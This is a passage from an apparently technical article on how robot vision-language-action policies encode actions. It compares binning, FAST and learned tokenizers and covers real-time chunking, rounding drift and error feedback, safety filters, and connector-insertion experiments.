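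Token policies are also random if they sample each token from the predicted probabilities. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most likely token, so it picks either the left bin or the right bin instead of averaging them.

### Where two chunks meet

Ordinary sampling does not tie one chunk to the next, so the robot may start to pass the post on the left under one chunk and on the right under the next. The time it takes to compute a chunk makes this worse. If generation takes δ seconds and the controller uses an action every Δ*t* seconds, the inference delay is *d* = ⌊δ/Δ*t*⌋ steps. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* calls a delay of zero "practically unattainable".

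If the arm waits for each new chunk (synchronous execution), the pauses slow it down and make its motion differ from the demonstrations. If it keeps executing the old chunk in the meantime (asynchronous execution), the first *d* actions of the new chunk are out of date by the time it arrives. The robot skips them and starts at the next action, from wherever the old chunk has moved the arm.

Suppose the paths to the left and right of the post both begin with five sideways steps of 10 mm. The model receives its images just before the swerve and takes three steps to compute a new chunk. In that time the old chunk moves the plug 30 mm to the left, but the new chunk passes the post on the right. If its commands are absolute or relative positions, the next target is 40 mm to the right of centre, 70 mm from the plug. Reaching it takes an acceleration of 8 m/s², averaged over the 100 ms steps, which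 is just under the 9 m/s² that Franka allows for the FR3.

With delta commands, which the plug robot uses, the jump disappears but the outcome may be worse. Either chunk alone would have taken the plug safely past the post, but only two of the new chunk's five steps to the right remain. They move the plug from 30 mm to 10 mm left of centre, directly in front of the post.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes the same kind of fork around an obstacle. A common remedy, temporal ensembling, averages the predictions that overlapping chunks make for the same moment. At a fork, this brings back the problem with regression, because averaging a path to the left with a path to the right gives a path into the obstacle. Temporal ensembling did poorly on the paper's simulated tasks even without any delay.

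### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues propose real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk continue the old one. It treats the join as an inpainting problem, like filling in the missing part of a picture. The first *d* actions of the new chunk are certain to come from the old chunk, so the method fixes them at their old values and generates the rest to fit.

At each sampling step, the software first estimates the finished chunk from the current sample, *Â* = *A*^τ + (1 − τ)*v*. It then compares *Â* with the remaining actions of the old chunk, *Y*, and adds a correction to the velocity:

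*v*′ = *v* + min(β, (τ² + (1 − τ)²)/(τ(1 − τ))) · *J*ᵀ*W*(*Y* − *Â*).

*J* is the derivative of *Â* with respect to *A*^τ, and it shows how to change the sample so that the finished chunk moves towards *Y*. The diagonal matrix *W* sets how strongly each time step counts. The weight is 1 for the first *d* actions, decays towards 0 over the rest of the overlap, and is 0 beyond the end of the old chunk. The gradual decay matters because a few fixed actions at the start may be too weak a signal to keep the new chunk on the same side. In the post example, the leftward actions already under way pull the sample towards the left path. (Similar corrections can steer a sample away from an obstacle.)

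Black and colleagues cap the strength of the correction with a constant, β, which they set to 5. With only five sampling steps and a much higher β, the generated chunks diverged, and their maximum acceleration rose as β increased. A badly tuned smoothing method can therefore cause violent motion, and the action head has no bound of its own to prevent it.

Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks with fast motion, using delays of zero to four steps and 2,048 trials per setting. It was the most robust to delay of the methods compared, which included plain switching, which ignores the old chunk, and a method that generates many chunks and picks one that fits the old chunk well.

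They then ran 480 trials on a real two-armed robot controlled by the VLA π0.5, on six tasks including striking a match and plugging in a network cable. The robot ran at 50 Hz with chunks of 50 actions. The normal delay was about 6 steps, and they added 100 or 200 ms, which raised it to about 11 or 16 steps.

| Method | Normal delay | 100 or 200 ms added |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting between chunks | ran, with pauses | slowed in proportion to the delay |
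| Temporal ensembling, two versions | ran | oscillated until the protective stop triggered |
| Real-time chunking | ran, with the highest throughput | no loss of throughput |

The two baselines that tripped the robot's protective stop were both versions of temporal ensembling. Plain switching was tested only in simulation, though one of the two versions came very close to it. That version executed 25 actions per chunk and averaged only where chunks overlapped. By the paper's formula, the overlap is 50 − 25 − 2*d* steps, where *d* is the delay. The overlap is about three steps at a delay of 11, and there is none at a delay of 16, so the version then amounts to plain switching.

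The result suggests that continuous heads don't guarantee smooth motion. π0.5 executes with a flow head, but poor handling of delay still made the arm shake. A limit outside the model stopped the arm, at least when the shaking was severe.

A later paper, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), removes the need for a correction term during execution by training the network to continue a given start. During training, the network receives the true first *d* actions of each demonstrated chunk without noise and learns to generate only the rest. The value of *d* varies at random because the delay on a real robot is not known in advance. In simulation, this method beat the original at delays of two steps or more and was marginally worse at zero and one. The two performed about equally well on a real robot that built boxes and made espresso.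 The new version follows only the fixed actions, not the rest of the overlap, and developers have to choose the range of delays before training.

### Do tokenized chunks jump too?

Black, Galliker and Levine attribute the jumps to chunking itself, which would mean tokenized policies have them too, but they did not test any tokenized policies. Their argument seems sound, because a tokenized policy also generates each chunk separately. Even with greedy decoding, a small change in the images can change the most likely first token from one that moves the robot left to one that moves it right.

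Older discrete policies had a worse version of the problem. Chi and colleagues compared their method with BET, which predicts action categories one time step at a time. BET could switch sides of the block at any step and failed to commit to either one. Predicting whole chunks prevents this switching within a chunk, whether the output is discrete or continuous.

Real-time chunking in its original form needs a diffusion or flow head, so tokenized policies would need another way to keep consecutive chunks consistent. This looks simple for binned chunks, because the software can insert the tokens for the first *d* time steps and let the model continue from there. FAST tokens don't allow this, because each one describes the whole chunk.

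FAST can also be too slow for real-time chunking, which requires *d* ≤ *s* ≤ *H* − *d*, where *d* is the delay in steps, *H* the chunk length and *s* the number of actions executed. A chunk must therefore be at least twice as long as the delay. On the plug robot, FAST takes 750 ms to generate a chunk, or seven full steps, but a chunk has only ten. Even a perfect method of joining FAST chunks would run out of actions unless the chunks were longer or generation were faster.

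### Training on tokens, moving with a flow head

Several recent models use action tokens only for training, because a new flow head starts with random weights and its early training signal can damage what the vision-language model has already learned. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot running the flow-based π0 that was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead. In another comparison, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the paper's method to reach similar performance.

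Knowledge insulation trains both outputs at once. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens and answer ordinary questions about images, while a flow expert learns to generate the continuous action chunk from the backbone's internal features. A stop-gradient prevents the expert's training signal from changing the backbone, and neither output can attend to the other. On the robot, only the flow expert generates actions. Freezing the backbone instead doesn't work, because a backbone never trained on robot data lacks the features the expert needs. Training the backbone on binned actions instead of FAST tokens worked better than continuous training alone, but not as well as FAST.

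π0.5 follows a related recipe in two stages. According to Driess and colleagues, it first trains on FAST tokens alone and then adds a flow expert for further training on both outputs.

*X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses residual codes whose first level is meant to capture the intent of a motion, such as moving towards a cup, and whose later levels add detail. Like knowledge insulation, the method switches off the token output at run time. Its reconstruction error is 17% higher than FAST's and about 3.5 times that of binning with 256 bins. Even so, a robot trained with these codes achieved 77.4% progress over seven real tasks, against 73.0% for one trained with FAST, with ten trials per task. The difference is modest for so few trials, but it makes sense that a less precise code did no harm, because the codes never reach the motors.

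SHAPE trains its backbone to predict FAST tokens for recordings of both people and robots, and also lets the flow expert's training signal reach the backbone. Li and colleagues then taught the robot new tasks from human demonstrations alone. It succeeded in 21 of 60 trials, compared with 7 of 60 when pretraining had left out the tokens. When they replaced the tokens with a continuous training target of similar strength, it succeeded in 11. Discrete targets may therefore have some advantage in training, though the difference between 11 and 21 could be chance (*p* = 0.055). Li and colleagues also found that decoding the tokens into motion was less reliable than using the flow expert.

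A robot that runs one of these hybrids decodes no tokens, so rounding, missing codewords, wrong tokens and undecodable sequences cannot affect its commands. It also avoids the long delay of generating tokens one by one. The flow head can still fail in its own ways, and if the backbone represents the scene wrongly, the expert still works from the same wrong features. Not every model trained on both tokens and continuous actions has these benefits. HybridVLA, as Driess and colleagues point out, still generates tokens one by one at run time.

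## Safe actions that a code cannot express

A policy that drives the robot with tokens can command only what its decoder can output. This expressible set is

*E* = {*D*(*z*)},

where *D* is the decoder and *z* runs over all the token sequences it can decode. Whether an action is safe depends on the state *s*, so let *S*(*s*) be the set of actions that are safe there. If *E* and *S*(*s*) have nothing in common, no amount of training will make the policy's own output safe in that state. A continuous head can in principle output any real number, so its design excludes no safe action, although the trained network may still pick a bad one.

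With OpenVLA's bins, the plug robot's action in one step can be any of 255 displacements, spaced 0.196 mm apart from −19.9 mm to +29.9 mm. A safe displacement can be missing because it lies outside this range or falls between two of these values.

### A retreat at half speed

Suppose a hand is 40 mm from the plug and approaches at 300 mm/s, or 30 mm per step. The plug could stay clear by retreating 40 mm per step, but that normalizes to −1.8, far below the 1st percentile. PyTorch's *UniformActionTokenizer*, a ready-made implementation of binning, clamps such values to the permitted range before assigning a bin. A demonstrated 40 mm retreat therefore becomes a training label for a 19.9 mm retreat, the largest that any token encodes. At that rate, the gap shrinks by about 10 mm per step, and the hand reaches the plug after 0.4 seconds.

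The documentation gives the largest rounding error as half a bin, which is about 0.1 mm here. That limit applies only to values inside the range the bins cover. The retreat is outside that range, so its error is 20 mm.

Percentiles are a poor way to choose this range because they depend on how often people made a movement, not on how badly the robot might need it. People who calmly demonstrate a task rarely pull the arm back fast, so the plug robot can advance at 299 mm/s but retreat at only 199 mm/s. Moving the lower limit to −40 mm would widen the bins from 0.20 to 0.27 mm, which seems a small loss of precision, but the policy would still need examples of when to retreat that fast. *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu et al., 2026) derives the range from a maximum speed instead. An arm that moves at up to 1.2 m/s and receives 15 commands per second needs steps of up to 80 mm in either direction.

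The FAST algorithm, as Pertsch and colleagues describe it, can express the retreat. It has no clipping step, so ten steps of −40 mm become a first coefficient of −57 and decode to −40.1 mm each. But the published code raises any coefficient below the lowest one in the tokenizer's training data to that lowest value. If the lowest was −32, which a steady retreat at the 1st percentile produces, the robot gets −20.3 mm per step, almost exactly the limit that binning imposes.

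A continuous head also saturates if the software clips its output to the range from −1 to 1. A developer can remove that clip, but a binned policy cannot output a value beyond its outermost bins.

### Standing still

Binning decodes each token to the centre of a bin, so the robot can stand still only if a bin is centred on zero motion. Liu, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *CarryQ* that a symmetric range with an even number of bins has an edge at zero and therefore no zero codeword. The mapping that PyTorch documents for OpenVLA has 255 bins, an odd number, so normalized zero has a codeword. For the plug robot, however, normalized zero is a 5 mm advance. Standing still is −0.2, which falls exactly on the edge between intervals 102 and 103, so it has no codeword.

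The table below gives the displacement, in mm per step, closest to zero that each encoding can hold for all ten steps of a chunk. The last column assumes a robot whose percentiles are symmetric.

| Encoding | Percentiles −20 and +30 mm | Percentiles −25 and +25 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bins | 0.31 | 1.56 |
| 255 bins, as in OpenVLA | 0.10 | 0 |
| 256 bins | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| FAST | 0.26 | 0 |

The alignment of the bins matters as much as their number. Adding one bin to OpenVLA's 255 brings the plug robot five times closer to standing still, but leaves the symmetric robot without a code for exactly zero motion. FAST does worse than the fine bins on the plug robot because a motionless chunk has a first coefficient of −6.3, which rounds to −6.

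At 0.31 mm per step, the plug moves forward at 3 mm/s. If it is meant to wait 1 mm from a fragile surface, it touches the surface on the fourth step, and with delta commands such errors can add up over a chunk. In the simulated demonstrations that Liu and colleagues examined, 9,427 of 58,254 translation coordinates, or about one in six, were exactly zero. Ordinary rounding on their even grids turns each of these zeros into half a bin of motion.

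Dong and colleagues fix this by adding an exact zero to each axis of their general-purpose tokenizer, which requires at most one extra codeword per axis. For the same reason, they use an odd number of grid points for rotations. On the simulated benchmark SimplerEnv, 18% of the displacements commanded with this tokenizer were within 1 mm of zero, compared with none for the version fitted to that benchmark alone. They suggest that such small movements may partly explain why the general-purpose tokenizer performed better there. The added zero might be one reason the policy made these movements.

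When the robot is supposed to wait, a continuous head also outputs values that are only close to zero. The error depends on the network and, for a flow head, on the noise it starts from. A fair comparison would measure how far the robot drifts in a minute of waiting under each kind of policy.

### Between two codewords

Now suppose the plug is half inserted in a socket on a slowly moving carriage. The carriage advances 2 mm per step, and the pins tolerate 1 mm of relative motion, so every displacement between 1 and 3 mm is safe. With 16 bins, the nearest codewords are 0.31 and 3.44 mm, so the safe set contains no codeword and any token the policy chooses bends the pins.

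With OpenVLA's bins, about ten codewords fall in that interval. An interval inside the range always contains a codeword if it is at least as wide as the spacing, so with 255 bins only a safe interval narrower than 0.2 mm could contain none. The spring-type controller from the first section settled 0.81 mm from its target even with clipping on, so a task with a 0.2 mm tolerance is probably beyond that arm regardless of how its actions are encoded. The problem becomes serious when designers use few codewords, for instance to shorten the vocabulary.

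They can have good reasons to use few. Dong and colleagues prove how many codewords a tokenizer needs to keep the decoded position within a tolerance ε of the intended one, provided that each step corrects the error left by the previous steps. If the displacements in one step span a range *R*, the minimum is

*N* = ⌈1 + *R*/(2ε)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the plug robot, *R* is 50 mm, so a 1 mm tolerance takes only 26 codewords, spaced 2 mm apart. But a guarantee about position is weaker than one about every step. The last two steps of the approach, 1 mm each, would come out as one step of 2 mm and one of zero. The plug arrives in the right place and is never more than 1 mm off, yet it makes the final contact at twice the demonstrated speed.

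On many robots, the gripper has the coarsest code. *ActionCodec2* comes in versions with 2, 11 or 21 gripper levels. With two levels, a policy can open or close the gripper but cannot hold it half closed around an egg. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026) also reduces the gripper values to open or closed before fine-tuning π0.5, even though π0.5 moves the robot with a flow head instead of action tokens.

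### What a filter can restore

A policy with a coarse code, like the one in the carriage example, can still be safe if something corrects its commands after decoding. A safety filter of the kind that Huang and colleagues built works with real numbers. If the policy proposes 3.44 mm, the filter returns 3 mm, the closest safe value, even though 3 mm has no token. The safety limiter in the real-robot experiments of Liu and colleagues also acts after decoding, on joint targets.

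Gaps between codewords therefore restrict the robot only when the software enforces the constraint on the tokens themselves, for instance by masking forbidden tokens. In the carriage example with 16 bins, a mask would forbid every token and leave the policy with no allowed output.

A filter can also lengthen the retreat. If its constraint requires the plug to move back by 40 mm, it will change −19.9 mm to −40 mm, as long as no later step clips the result. But the filter must detect the hand to do this. If the policy detects a hazard that the filter doesn't model, it is still limited to its own vocabulary, which doesn't include the 40 mm retreat.

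The lack of an exact zero is harder to correct with a filter. A plug that creeps through free space at 3 mm/s violates no constraint, so the filter doesn't intervene until the plug is close to something. A deadband, which treats any displacement of less than half a bin as zero, would stop the creep but also remove the smallest intended movements.

Systems that use tokens only to evaluate actions have a related problem. In *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a flow head generates 16 chunks. The backbone encodes each one with a variant of FAST and scores it by the probability of its tokens. The robot then executes the highest-scoring chunk in its continuous form, so the tokens don't restrict which actions it can take. With this method, one model's average score rose from 49.5% to 71.4% on real tasks resembling the training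 data.

But chunks with the same tokens receive the same score. In the running example, the demonstrated motion of 70 mm and its reconstruction of 73.7 mm both encode as 3, 6, −1, −1, so the score cannot distinguish a plug that stops at the socket from one that pushes almost 4 mm further. Zhao and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond 1,024 buckets, but this may hold for success rates and not for contact forces.

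### Limits that come with the code

The last bin also has an advantage, because it limits every command and a flow head does not. A dirty lens or an absurd instruction can make the plug robot do the wrong thing, but no command can exceed 0.3 m/s along this axis.

FAST's finite vocabulary also bounds its outputs, but much more loosely. If the tokenizer's integers run from −32 to 32, the longest possible first step is 240 mm, which results from predicting 32 for all ten coefficients of the plug robot's chunk. That is a speed of 2.4 m/s, still under the 3.0 m/s that Franka allows for the FR3. A trained policy is very unlikely to produce this sequence, but the decoder does not prevent it.

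Binning delta commands limits the plug's speed but not its position, since ten steps at the top of the range move it 299 mm. Binning absolute commands keeps each target inside the region the bins cover, but consecutive targets may lie at opposite ends of that region.

Binning's bounded output seems to be a real advantage, but it is easy to copy. One line of code can clip a continuous head's output, or a decoded FAST chunk, to the range from −1 to 1. This bounds actions as tightly as binning does, without leaving gaps between the allowed values. But clipping also brings back saturation, so a limit that blocks an 80 mm lunge also halves the 40 mm retreat. Developers who clip actions should set the upper and lower limits separately and allow larger movements away from people.

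### Why learned codebooks give no error bound

With binning, anyone can calculate the worst error for a motion before the robot makes it. This isn't possible with a learned codebook, because its training minimizes the average error over recorded motions only, which doesn't limit the error on a motion that nobody recorded.

Suppose the plug robot's recordings contain only advances and pauses. The first DCT coefficient, *C*₀, is −0.63 for a pause and −3.16 for a retreat of 20 mm per step. No recording has a value near −3.16, so nothing in training moves a code there, and the lowest code may well be the pause. The later lists of a residual codebook hold only small corrections, which cannot turn a pause into this retreat. With such a codebook, the robot can at best stand still when the hand approaches.

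Dong and colleagues put an upper limit on the share of possible paths that any such codebook can cover. With *m* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*, it can output at most *V*ᵐ different chunks, and each chunk covers only the small region of paths within tolerance of it. Their example uses eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 and chunks of 32 steps in three dimensions, with steps of up to 80 mm per axis and a tolerance of 5 mm. The codebook then covers at most 2⁻³⁰⁴ of the paths that the speed limit allows, however its developers train it.

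Almost all of those paths are random shaking, with a new direction at every step, which the robot doesn't need to express, so the number is less serious than it sounds. The count also depends on the robot. For the simpler plug robot, binning gives 255¹⁰ possible chunks, about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is close to the 10²⁴ sequences that OAT's tokens allow. But OAT's learned codewords can be located only by decoding them, whereas binning's lie on a known grid.

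Learned codes can be imprecise even on familiar data. For chunks of 20 steps, Dong and colleagues measured how far the decoded position was from the original. The 95th-percentile error was 10.6 mm for FAST, 32.1 mm for X-Tokenizer, 37.2 mm for OAT and 53.4 mm for ActionCodec, an earlier learned tokenizer. All three learned tokenizers had trained on the kind of data used in the study. These figures include errors that add up over the chunk, and they come from the developers of a competing method, which had an error of 4.55 mm. Even so, an error of 30 to 50 mm is large enough to matter near a person, and it comes from encoding and decoding alone, before any mistakes by a policy.

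A developer could test for the worst gaps before deployment by encoding motions that the robot might need in an emergency, such as a fast retreat, a full stop and a very slow approach, and comparing the decoded versions with the originals. This test takes minutes and works for any tokenizer.

### Training data without pauses

Even a code with an exact zero is of little use if the policy never learns to choose it, and developers often delete the training examples that would teach it. *OpenVLA* reports removing every "no-op", an action with almost no translation or rotation and no change in the gripper, before fine-tuning on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. The paper calls this step crucial because the model otherwise learned to imitate the no-ops and froze indefinitely in certain states.

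Suppose demonstrators pause for two seconds before they insert the plug. The camera image hardly changes during the pause, so the data contain 20 examples that pair this image with "stay" and one that pairs it with "advance". A policy that always takes the most likely token would choose "stay", receive the same image again, and freeze forever. A policy that samples from the predicted probabilities would take 21 steps on average to advance, about as long as the demonstrators took.

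Flow and diffusion heads sample actions, so they should idle less often. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) supports this only in part. Idling accounted for 84.9% of the failures of its main policy, PAC, on a set of simulated two-armed tasks. A diffusion policy idled less, but idling was still a significant cause of its failures. PAC's predictions also varied less in idle states than in other states, which suggests that it kept predicting one useless action rather than several competing good ones.

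Researchers therefore now commonly delete pauses from the training data for both kinds of policy. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* dropped about a third of a motion planner's actions after OpenVLA kept getting stuck. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) removes idle frames before training a flow-matching policy. *SCAP* (2026), which trains a continuous action expert, removes pauses of any length from the beginning, middle and end of each demonstration.

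After such filtering, hardly any examples show the whole arm at rest. Single coordinates can still be zero, so a binned policy learns the token for zero on each axis, but it is rarely trained to output zero on all axes at once. It is also never shown that it should hold still once a task is finished. In *Practice Makes Policies*, which drops frames in which no joint moves by more than 0.001 rad, separate software ends the run once the joints have moved by less than 0.02 rad for eight inference steps in a row, or after 25 rounds.

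The filters can also delete slow movement. For a joint half a metre from the hand, the threshold of 0.001 rad per frame corresponds to half a millimetre of hand movement, or 7.5 mm/s at 15 frames per second. The plug's final approach, at 10 mm/s, is only slightly above that. If a more cautious demonstrator moved slower than 7.5 mm/s, the filters would remove the approach, and the policy would learn from the faster ones.

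Removing low-motion frames from training data may also make a robot less likely to follow instructions. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that a model pretrained without these frames more often did a different task from the one instructed. The researchers suspect that low-motion data makes the instruction more important during training. Several of their tasks start from identical scenes, so only the text tells the robot which object to pick up.

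In free space, an arm that freezes is usually safer than one that keeps moving, but if the arm is pressing on someone's hand, freezing is worse. Either way, deleting all pauses removes deliberate waiting along with hesitation, and a robot that works near people needs to be able to wait.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tries to teach a policy to wait by fine-tuning GR00T N1.7, a model with a continuous action head. In 15% of the training samples, it replaced the instruction with text that doesn't ask for a task and set the target to zero hand motion over the whole chunk, with the gripper unchanged. One of the checkpoints succeeded in 95.0% of ordinary benchmark trials, compared with 92.5% for a model trained without the replacements. A policy can apparently learn from examples of standing still without freezing mid-task, as long as its input indicates when to wait.

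## Rounding errors that accumulate or shake the arm

Even when a code has a command close to every movement the robot needs, rounding leaves a small error in each step. If the errors keep pointing the same way, they add up and the arm drifts off its path, but if they keep changing direction, the arm stays near the path and shakes.

### How small errors add up

Let *eₜ* be the decoded displacement minus the intended one at step *t*. With delta commands, the target after *m* steps is off by the sum of these errors. In *CarryQ*, Liu and colleagues split the square of that sum into two parts:

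(Σ *eₜ*)² = Σ *eₜ*² + 2 Σ *eᵢeⱼ*,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of steps with *i* < *j*. The first part, *L*, adds up the size of each error on its own. The second part, *X*, is positive when errors at different steps tend to share a sign and negative when they cancel.

If every error equals ε, then *L* = *m*ε². Each of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs contributes 2ε², so *X* = *m*(*m* − 1)ε² and the squared drift *L* + *X* is *m*²ε². A run twice as long therefore drifts twice as far. If the errors instead alternate between +ε and −ε over an even number of steps, *L* is the same but *X* = −*m*ε², so the drift is zero. The average size of the error per step, which most reconstruction tests report, is the same in both cases.

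Errors that share a sign typically come from slow, steady motion. When the plug robot advances 1 mm per step, OpenVLA's bins round every step to 1.08 mm, so after ten steps the plug is 0.8 mm too far ahead. With 16 bins, every step rounds to 0.31 mm, and the plug is 6.9 mm short after ten steps.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 120 recorded demonstrations, where they looked at runs of four to eight steps in which one coordinate kept moving in the same direction. With 16 bins, all the errors had the same sign in 50% of the runs whose steps averaged at most half a bin, compared with 6% of the faster runs. Such slow runs are rarer with finer bins. Of the 6,302 runs, 617 were that slow with 16 bins and 46 with 64. Drift also occurs outside slow runs. Over all chunks in these demonstrations, *X* made up 78% of the squared error at the end of a chunk with 16 bins and 74% with 64.

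### How far a FAST chunk drifts

In FAST, rounding the lowest coefficient, *C*₀, shifts every step of a chunk in the same direction, by up to 0.4 mm on the plug robot. Over ten steps, the error can reach 4 mm.

These figures depend on how the software scales the transform. The released code, *processing_action_tokenizer.py*, calls SciPy's DCT with the option norm="ortho", which makes the matrix of coefficients orthonormal, according to SciPy's documentation. *C*₀ therefore enters each of the *N* steps with weight 1/√*N*, as in the earlier decoding formula. At the default scale of 10, rounding changes *C*₀ by at most 0.05, which shifts the end point of the chunk by at most 0.05√*N* in normalized units. The cosines for the other coefficients sum to zero over a full chunk, so they affect the path but not the end point.

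Pertsch and colleagues recommend one-second chunks. At 50 Hz, the plug robot's chunk would have 50 steps, but each displacement and its normalization range would be a fifth as large. The worst error at the end of the chunk would be 1.8 mm.

The example chunk comes close to the worst case, because its scaled *C*₀ of 2.53 rounds up to 3. After six steps in the decoded motion, the plug is 4.4 mm ahead of the demonstration. It reaches the socket during the seventh step at 39 mm/s, whereas the plug arrives in the tenth step at 10 mm/s in the demonstration and 11 mm/s in the binned version. By the end of the FAST chunk, the target lies 3.7 mm beyond the point of contact. With the spring stiffness of 2,000 N/m from the first section, the plug presses with about 7 N, compared with less than 1 N after binning. The difference comes entirely from rounding, though it would not break a sturdy plug.

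Each new chunk starts from the measured position, and the policy receives new images, so the drift from one chunk usually does not carry over. But it can recur if the robot keeps making the same motion. For example, when the plug robot should stand still, FAST's rounding makes it creep forward by 2.6 mm in every chunk. That would add up to 15 cm in a minute if the policy never corrected it.

To measure drift without any correction, Dong and colleagues encoded LIBERO demonstrations, decoded them and replayed the result in simulation with no policy or cameras. The original recordings succeed every time. FAST reproduced individual actions to within 1 mm but drifted by about 40 mm per episode, and 90% of its replays succeeded. Dong and colleagues' own tokenizer, ActionCodec2, drifted by less than 5 mm, and 97% of its replays succeeded. With the other chunk tokenizers, at most 80% of replays succeeded.

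Most of FAST's replays succeeded despite 40 mm of drift. LIBERO tasks evidently leave a lot of room for error, so success on them is weak evidence that an arm would clear a nearby hand. Even within a single chunk of 20 steps, the error exceeded 5 mm in 48% of chunks for FAST and in 80% to 92% for three learned tokenizers.

### Error feedback

CarryQ reduces drift without changing the codewords. It remembers the rounding error from each step and adds it to the next command before rounding again:

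*uₜ* = *aₜ* + *rₜ*, *qₜ* = the codeword nearest *uₜ*, *rₜ*₊₁ = *uₜ* − *qₜ*.

Here *aₜ* is the intended displacement, *qₜ* is the decoded one, and the remainder *r* starts at zero. These rules give *qₜ* − *aₜ* = *rₜ* − *rₜ*₊₁. When we add up the errors over *m* steps, the intermediate remainders cancel, leaving a total error of −*rₘ*₊₁. Unless a command falls outside the range, the remainder is at most half a bin, so the position error is too, however long the run. Audio converters and methods for compressing training signals have long used the same idea.

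For the slow advance of 1 mm per step with 16 bins, the decoded steps become

0.31, 0.31, 3.44, 0.31, 0.31, 0.31, 3.44, 0.31, 0.31, 0.31 mm.

With error feedback, the plug travels 9.4 mm instead of 3.1 mm and stays within 1.5 mm of where it should be. But it no longer moves steadily: in two of the ten steps it moves at 34 mm/s, more than three times the intended speed, and in the others it barely moves.

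Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they replayed 230 demonstrations from six LIBERO tasks, using 3 to 7 bits per coordinate (8 to 128 bins). Error feedback raised the average squared error of individual commands by 40% but cut the summed error per chunk by 87%, and replay success rose from 66% to 96%. The researchers had picked these tasks partly because coarse rounding hurt performance on them, but success rose slightly more, from 59% to 93%, on twelve further tasks chosen without regard to the outcome. With learned codebooks the gain was smaller, from 70% to 79%.

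In the six-task replays, the squared change from one command to the next grew more than fivefold. Liu and colleagues point out that this measures variation in the decoded commands, not physical jerk. The controller and the arm's inertia smooth the commands before they become motion. A designer who adds error feedback to a robot that works near people should still check how much of that variation reaches the arm.

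### The fewest codewords that prevent drift

ActionCodec2 also corrects each step for the error left by earlier steps. Its formula for the number of codewords per axis, used in the last section, is *N* = ⌈1 + *R*/(2ε)⌉, where *R* is the range of displacements in one step and ε is the tolerance on position.

Before a step, the decoded position may already be off by up to ε in either direction. The next displacement can take any value in a range of length *R*, so the gap that the next codeword must close can lie anywhere in an interval of length *R* + 2ε. A codeword brings the error back within tolerance only if the gap is within ε of it, so each codeword covers a length of 2ε. Covering the whole interval therefore takes (*R* + 2ε)/(2ε) codewords, rounded up, as the formula states.

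Dong and colleagues prove that no decoder that reads one symbol per step can guarantee recovery from every permitted error with fewer. This holds even if a symbol's effect depends on the decoded position and even if the encoder knows the whole trajectory in advance. (For rotations they prove only upper and lower bounds.)

Their example uses a tolerance of 5 mm, codewords 10 mm apart and three steps of 3.4 mm:

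| Step | Intended position | Plain rounding | Error | With feedback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 mm | 0 mm | 3.4 mm | 0 mm | 3.4 mm |
| 2 | 6.8 mm | 0 mm | 6.8 mm | 10 mm | −3.2 mm |
| 3 | 10.2 mm | 0 mm | 10.2 mm | 10 mm | 0.2 mm |

Plain rounding reduces every step to zero, so the robot never moves, and its error exceeds the tolerance at the second step. With feedback, the error stays within 5 mm throughout.

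The number of codewords needed depends on how far the robot can move in one step, not on the size of its workspace. At this tolerance, an arm that moves up to 80 mm in either direction per step needs 17 codewords per axis, whereas encoding absolute positions across a 4 m workspace would take 400 bins.

As in the last section, the guarantee covers position but not speed. At 15 Hz, steps of 3.4 mm should move the robot at a steady 51 mm/s, but a robot following the decoded actions stands still, moves at 150 mm/s and stands still again. Dong and colleagues also built a version in which the codewords represent changes in velocity, which should reduce these jumps in speed.

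The theorem also covers only encoding and decoding. It ensures that the tokens for a demonstration decode to something close to that demonstration. If a policy later predicts a wrong token, the decoder cannot correct the mistake because it has no intended path to compare with. New camera images may help the policy correct it.

### Plugging in a connector

Inserting a connector is a harder test of drift than most LIBERO tasks, because even a small misalignment can cause failure. Liu and colleagues tested error feedback on a simulated Franka arm that had to insert a USB-C plug or a two-bladed charger. The OpenVLA-OFT policy predicted eight actions at 10 Hz, and the robot executed four before the next prediction. Software rounded the policy's real-valued actions to codewords before passing them to the controller. The team ran each combination of task, rounding method and precision 120 times.

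On a real PiPER arm, π0.5 had to insert a charging connector into a power strip, again with four actions per prediction. A meter checked for an electrical connection. The software converted the flow head's joint angles into increments, rounded the increments and added them back up. Each setting had 50 trials.

| Test | Bits per coordinate | Plain rounding | Error feedback | No rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
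| Simulated USB-C and charger | 8 | 15.4% | 43.3% | not tested |
| Simulated USB-C and charger | 6 | 8.3% | 28.3% | not tested |
| Simulated USB-C and charger | 4 | 2.9% | 10.8% | not tested |
| Real charging connector | 6 | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| Real charging connector | 4 | 6% | 36% | 18% |

At 8 bits, the simulated robot succeeded with error feedback but failed with plain rounding from 73 of the 240 starting states. The reverse happened from only 6, so the gain from error feedback is real. But without an unrounded run, we can't tell how much of the 85% failure rate with plain rounding came from the rounding and how much from a policy that was bad at insertion.

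The real-robot experiment provides that baseline. The original flow output succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts, and plain rounding to 6 bits did almost as well, with 8. Error feedback unexpectedly achieved 21, well above the original output it was supposed to reproduce (*p* = 0.016 by Fisher's exact test). Less drift cannot explain this, because the unrounded commands have no rounding drift. The alternating commands may have wiggled the connector into place, as people do with a stiff plug. Random rounding, which also adds variation, did not help in a simulated can-placing task, but that task doesn't involve a tight fit.

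Rounding absolute joint targets instead of increments keeps rounding errors from accumulating, but the robot still succeeded in only 4% of trials at 4 bits and 12% at 6 bits, no better than with rounded increments. Presumably, the bins were coarser because they had to cover a wider range of values.

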